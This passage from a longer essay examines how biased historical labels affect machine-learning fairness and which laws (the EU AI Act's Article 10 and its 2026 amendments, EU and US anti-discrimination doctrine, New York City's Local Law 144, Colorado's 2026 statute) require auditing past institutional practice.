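An audit can pass a system that has the wrong objective, such as the hospital algorithm, which predicted costs instead of illness. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for audits that give authority to a political choice turned into a technical target. They think auditors should ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, who is harmed by errors and who can challenge a decision. An auditor could answer these questions by examining how an institution works now, without reconstructing every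 decision in its training data.

### What the institution may owe

A bank that reaches fair results from now on may still owe something for its past. In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis summarises a paper she wrote with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang. They think that research on fair machine learning wrongly assumes that good enough data and mathematics could uncover a society that rewards merit, an assumption Davis calls *algorithmic idealism*. She argues that because society has always been stratified, designers should pay attention to people's social groups to correct inequality, and should be willing to conclude that an algorithm is the wrong tool. She sees technical changes as a small part of a remedy that communities should lead.

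Her main evidence against fairness work is that discrimination persists, but this does not show how much discrimination there would be without that work. She also does not say how much a particular lender should do, or for whom. Published histories of housing and lending may be enough to establish a claim to redress for a whole group, but redress from one institution to the people it harmed requires more specific evidence.

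Suppose the bank that once delayed applications from four postcodes builds a new model from randomly approved loans, and the model passes every output audit. The people who withdrew their applications during the two-month review are no better off. Eidelson's objection to inequality between groups would give the bank no special reason to look for them, since his argument does not depend on who caused the inequality. If the bank does owe them something, it needs the withdrawn files and the managers' instruction to find out who they were.

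## What the law requires

A bank may have no legal duty to look for the applicants its managers delayed, even if it has a moral duty to do so. Most laws on automated decisions require a description of the data or a measurement of the results, but few require anyone to investigate how an institution made decisions in the past. The main exception is in US constitutional law, where a public body that wants to use race to correct a disparity must first have evidence of past discrimination.

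| Rule | What someone has to know | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | The dataset, including its origin and what it should measure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU ban on indirect discrimination | The output, and the justification for any disadvantage | In force |
| US disparate impact law | The output, and the justification for any gap | In force, but federal agencies are retreating from it |
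| New York City's hiring rule | The output | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| US equal protection, when a public body corrects by race | The practice, including the body's own part in past discrimination | In force |

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Article 10 requires these developers to manage their training data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and it lists what this involves. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The table applies some of the listed items to the imaginary company and the facts in its sample documentation.

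| What the developer must address | What this could bring out about the hiring files |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and the original purpose of collecting personal data | The personnel department kept the files to fill posts, not to train a model |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Engineers removed 140 people who missed an interview |
| Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | "Suitable" means that one manager approved the applicant |
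| Possible biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | Managers may have overlooked more suitable people in group B |
| Gaps and shortcomings, and how to address them | Nobody followed up the 1,400 people labelled "unsuitable" |

The item on assumptions is the most useful here because a developer who has to write down what the label measures is less likely to treat a manager's approval as a fact about the applicant. The item on biases emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in predictive policing.

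Article 10 does not mention interviews with former staff, old manuals or bonus rules. The company could compare the labels, find that managers approved 36% of group A and 24% of group B, and state its assumption that the managers were even-handed. A regulator could reasonably object that the company had assumed there was no bias instead of checking for it. The company might answer that objection without investigating the managers, by having reviewers judge a sample of the rejected applicants again. Article 10 therefore requires an audit of the dataset, though some of the audit's questions are hard to answer well without knowing the practice that produced the labels.

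The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. (The summary on the Commission's page, which isn't legally binding, says simply that the data must be free of errors.) This standard could matter for label bias if regulators count a suitable applicant labelled "unsuitable" as an error.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

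The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the duties on origin, assumptions and bias without changing them. For systems in areas such as hiring and credit, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

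If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank that launched a credit model in mid-2027 and kept the same design might therefore never have to examine its old loan files under Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a welfare office like Rotterdam's could rely on this exemption only until then.

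The amendments also changed who may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Article 10 used to give this permission to developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Under the article, these added groups have no obligation to look for bias. The permission is already in force, so a developer can check its data before the main duties apply.

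But its conditions could make auditing harder. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. It must not let other parties access the sensitive records, which seems to rule out sending them to an outside auditor, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so a later auditor could not repeat the test. Another amendment lets public equality bodies request the documentation that developers keep under the Act, and requires the supervising authority to obtain it for them where necessary.

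### How far EU equality law looks to the past

Older EU laws against discrimination apply whether or not a decision involves AI. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, explain these laws using two ideas of equality. *Formal equality* means treating people in the same situation alike. *Substantive equality* takes account of groups' different starting positions, because equal treatment may leave them as unequal as before.

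The EU's ban on *direct discrimination*, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute, fits formal equality. Its ban on *indirect discrimination* partly fits substantive equality. An apparently neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, an employer that bases new workers' salaries on what they earned in their previous jobs may discriminate indirectly against women, because this carries an existing pay gap into the new job.

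A 2023 EU directive forbids employers to ask applicants what they used to earn. Legislators judged past pay-setting once for all employers, so no employer has to study how another firm set its salaries. Such a ban takes less work than auditing past practices and can replace an audit when a feature carries the same injustice almost everywhere. It would not work for a feature such as attendance at a college that only one company's managers favoured.

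Wachter and colleagues criticise bias-preserving metrics, which take the recorded differences between groups as their starting point. They argue that if the law's substantive aim is to reduce inherited inequality, a company should not treat that inequality as neutral. This is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but courts have derived more modest duties from it, and an unjust history behind a gap is not enough to make the gap unlawful. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme to make up for the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. Weerts and colleagues add that an employer may be able to justify selecting on education even if past discrimination helped cause the differences in education.

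### When a correction counts as positive action

History becomes more important when a company wants to correct its model. In EU law, *positive action* means measures that redress past discrimination or disadvantage, from targeted advertising to quotas. Member states may adopt such measures but are generally not required to, and the Court of Justice has been strict about preferences in hiring.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave women "absolute and unconditional priority" over equally qualified men in areas where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it struck down a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man. These rulings allow a preference between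 equally qualified candidates only if it isn't automatic.

Many fairness interventions would fail this test. An employer that sets a lower threshold for women prefers a woman to a man with the same score, and does so automatically. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat candidates whose scores differ by at most 0.05 as equally qualified and prefer the underrepresented group among them. Even then, someone would have to be able to review each case and overrule the preference.

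They argue, however, that many interventions are not positive action at all. If managers underrated women, a model that copies their labels discriminates too, and correcting the labels only stops the discrimination. In 2023, the developers of the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures.

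Suppose group A in the hiring files are men and group B are women. In one of the possible histories, 32% of the women were suitable, and the managers recognised 75% of them, compared with 90% of the suitable men. Even-handed managers would have recognised 90% of the suitable women too, and so approved 28.8% of the women instead of 24%. If the women's approval rate is raised from 24% to match the men's 36%, the first 4.8 percentage points correct the managers' bias and the remaining 7.2 are a preference for women.

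The full 12 points would be a correction if the groups were equally suitable, but a preference if the managers were even-handed. Weerts and colleagues recognise that this difference matters legally, yet the files are the same in either case. They also warn that an algorithm that simply equalises approval rates doesn't identify which women the managers overlooked, and could overcorrect.

The company therefore has a legal reason to find out how its managers judged people, though no rule requires it to, because evidence of bias could let it avoid the strict test for positive action. That evidence need not come from an audit of its own managers. For a hospital algorithm, Weerts and colleagues would accept published research on unequal access to care in the place where the hospital uses the algorithm.

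Their argument still needs support from the courts, which have decided few cases about algorithms. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that there is a natural line between avoiding discrimination and positive action, because where it falls depends on the baseline chosen. They would prefer a duty to take active steps against discrimination, including justifying any prediction target associated with a protected attribute. The company would then have to answer the question about the managers itself.

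### Disparate impact in the United States

US law also has separate rules for intentional discrimination and for *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice has unequal effects. The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department, then began requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for better jobs. The Court held that an employer cannot keep a neutral requirement that preserves the effects of earlier discrimination unless the requirement is related to the job.

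That history helped motivate the doctrine, but claimants do not have to prove anything similar. In employment cases, Congress wrote the test into law in 1991, and it has three stages:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

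If the hiring company's groups differed by race, the claimant could begin with the approval rates of 24% and 36%, a ratio of 0.67, without showing what the managers had done. The company would then have to connect the model's scores to job performance, and accuracy on the managers' own labels would be poor evidence of that. Federal guidelines from 1978 told employers to examine how they gathered performance ratings, in case the method unfairly changed one group's scores. A practice audit could therefore help the claimant attack the company's justification or help the company defend it.

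The federal government has been retreating from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate its use as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, then told its staff to close cases that relied on it. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

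These steps did not repeal the 1991 law, and workers can still sue. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which notes that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. They say unjustified disparate impact is still unlawful and the ban can still be enforced, and they recommend that organisations collect data as one way to check their own policies. The guidance creates no new duties, and it cannot replace federal investigators, who can demand a company's files before anyone goes to court. Without those investigators, outsiders will probably find it harder to learn how a company produced its labels.

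### Counting results in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require an audit of a hiring algorithm. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules specify how the auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that scores people, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If that share is 45% for one group and 55% for the highest-scoring group, the first group's ratio is 0.82.

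The rules say that the auditor should normally use "historical data", which means records of the tool's own use with candidates, not the data that trained it. The auditor can therefore complete the required calculations without learning what the label was, who assigned it or why. The city also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.67 can still comply with the audit rule, although the employer may be liable under other laws.

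Such a rule is easy to check and gives applicants information they would otherwise lack, but it could not show whether biased managers caused a gap between groups A and B.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required developers to document how they had examined their data sources for suitability and possible bias, much as Article 10 does. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive". The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

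Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to give its customers a description of the categories of data that trained the system, "to the extent known". A description such as "ten years of personnel files" might be enough. A company that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so the imaginary hiring company would not have to provide a description.

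After an unfavourable decision, applicants have the right to ask what types of personal data the system used and where the data came from. They can correct factual mistakes but not opinions, predictions or scores, so a rejected applicant could correct a wrong date of birth but probably not a former manager's opinion that she was unsuitable. Where commercially reasonable, applicants can also have a person reconsider the decision.

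Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Colorado's existing bans on discrimination still apply, however, and complying with the new rules is no defence to a discrimination lawsuit. In such a lawsuit, a court would divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the system. The history of the training data could matter as evidence, although nobody was required to record it beforehand.

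### When a US public body must prove past discrimination

The US Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, and courts apply *strict scrutiny* when a public body treats people differently by race. The body needs a compelling reason and must tailor the measure narrowly to it, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, point out that many fairness interventions would count as racial classifications. A separate threshold for each racial group works much like the University of Michigan's former practice of adding 20 points, on a 150-point scale, to the admissions scores of underrepresented minorities. The Supreme Court struck down that practice in 2003.

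Ho and Xiang look for a legal basis in government contracting cases, where courts have sometimes allowed explicit numerical preferences, such as letting a minority-owned firm win with a slightly higher bid. The government must have a "strong basis in evidence" that a remedy is necessary, so it usually commissions a *disparity study*, which compares the share of qualified firms that minorities own with the share of contracts those firms receive. If minorities own 20% of the qualified firms and win 12% of the contracts, the gap is eight percentage points. Many studies add interviews or other evidence of intentional discrimination, and a statistical analysis to rule out other explanations.

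This combination is close to a practice audit, and courts examine its quality. One federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department preference because the disparity studies behind it were not robust enough. The court did not object to different thresholds in themselves.

Ho and Xiang want designers of algorithms to work the same way, by measuring how much discrimination the institution caused and correcting only that much. Suppose a city had chosen contractors with the same results as the hiring files, and studies showed that biased officials had caused 4.8 percentage points of group B's 12-point shortfall. Under this approach, the city could correct at most 4.8 points. In the EU, a company could correct only those 4.8 points without invoking positive action.

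Knowing the cause of a disparity can also change which correction makes sense. Ho and Xiang discuss a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk tool to assess men and women separately because women had a lower recorded rate of reoffending. But if courts had been more lenient with women than with men who did the same things, the lower rate would partly reflect that leniency, and separate assessment would preserve it. An engineer would need to know how courts had treated men and women before deciding whether to assess them separately.

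The approach is less useful to private employers. Constitutional equal protection applies to public bodies, and Ho and Xiang note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed adjusting employment test scores by race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to base decisions on race. Private employers can adopt voluntary plans to correct a clear imbalance in their workforce, but a separate hiring threshold for each race would be very hard to defend.

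### Whose discrimination, and how long ago

The contracting cases require evidence against the institution itself. In *Bakke* (1978), the medical school at the University of California, Davis had opened too recently to have much history of discrimination. Justice Powell rejected general "societal discrimination" as a reason for racial preferences, calling it a concept that "may be ageless in its reach into the past".

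Ho and Xiang worry that this standard will leave many biases uncorrected. For example, a public agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's records could spread the company's bias but would struggle to show that it was responsible for that bias. In another example, elective computer science courses predict job performance less well for minority applicants, because many felt alienated in those classes and took fewer of them. An employer that knew this could give the courses less weight for those applicants, but it might also struggle to show responsibility because it did not run the classes.

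They suggest some ways around the problem. A company that takes over another can sometimes inherit liability for the other's discrimination, and courts might treat reorganised agencies similarly. In *Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court suggested that a government could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory private market, for example by spending public money there. The government would still have to identify the specific discrimination.

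The law sets no fixed limit on how far back an institution can look. Ho and Xiang infer that it can look as far back as it has evidence connecting old acts to present disparities. But a court can decide that the connection has ended. In 2007, the Supreme Court heard a case about a Kentucky school district that had once segregated its pupils by law. A lower court had since found that the district had eliminated the effects of segregation as far as practicable, and the Supreme Court held that the district could no longer use that past to justify assigning pupils by race. A public body with excellent records of old discrimination might therefore still be unable to rely on them.

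Later rulings have made this route more important and narrower. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected two universities' race-conscious admissions programmes, which the universities had justified by the benefits of a diverse student body. The Court left open remedies for specific, identified past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Ho and Xiang had suggested that a university might justify extra points for minority applicants by measuring how much its preference for the children of alumni had disadvantaged them. After the 2023 decision, the university would probably also have to show that the preference had been illegal.

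Lower courts have applied the ruling to contracting. In July 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged when it admitted firms to a contracting programme. National figures on disparities had not shown the specific discrimination that the presumption was meant to remedy. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue an employer for discrimination. A white applicant or a man could therefore challenge a correction more easily in parts of the country where courts had applied the higher standard.

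Under these requirements, a public body that wants to adjust its model by race has a strong reason to audit its past decisions. But it may have to argue that it broke the law, and the people it harmed could use the same evidence to sue. It may prefer changes that do not classify anyone by race, such as dropping a feature that reflects officials' old preferences or predicting illness instead of cost. Ho and Xiang warn that a court might still apply strict scrutiny if it believed the public body had chosen a feature as a substitute for race.
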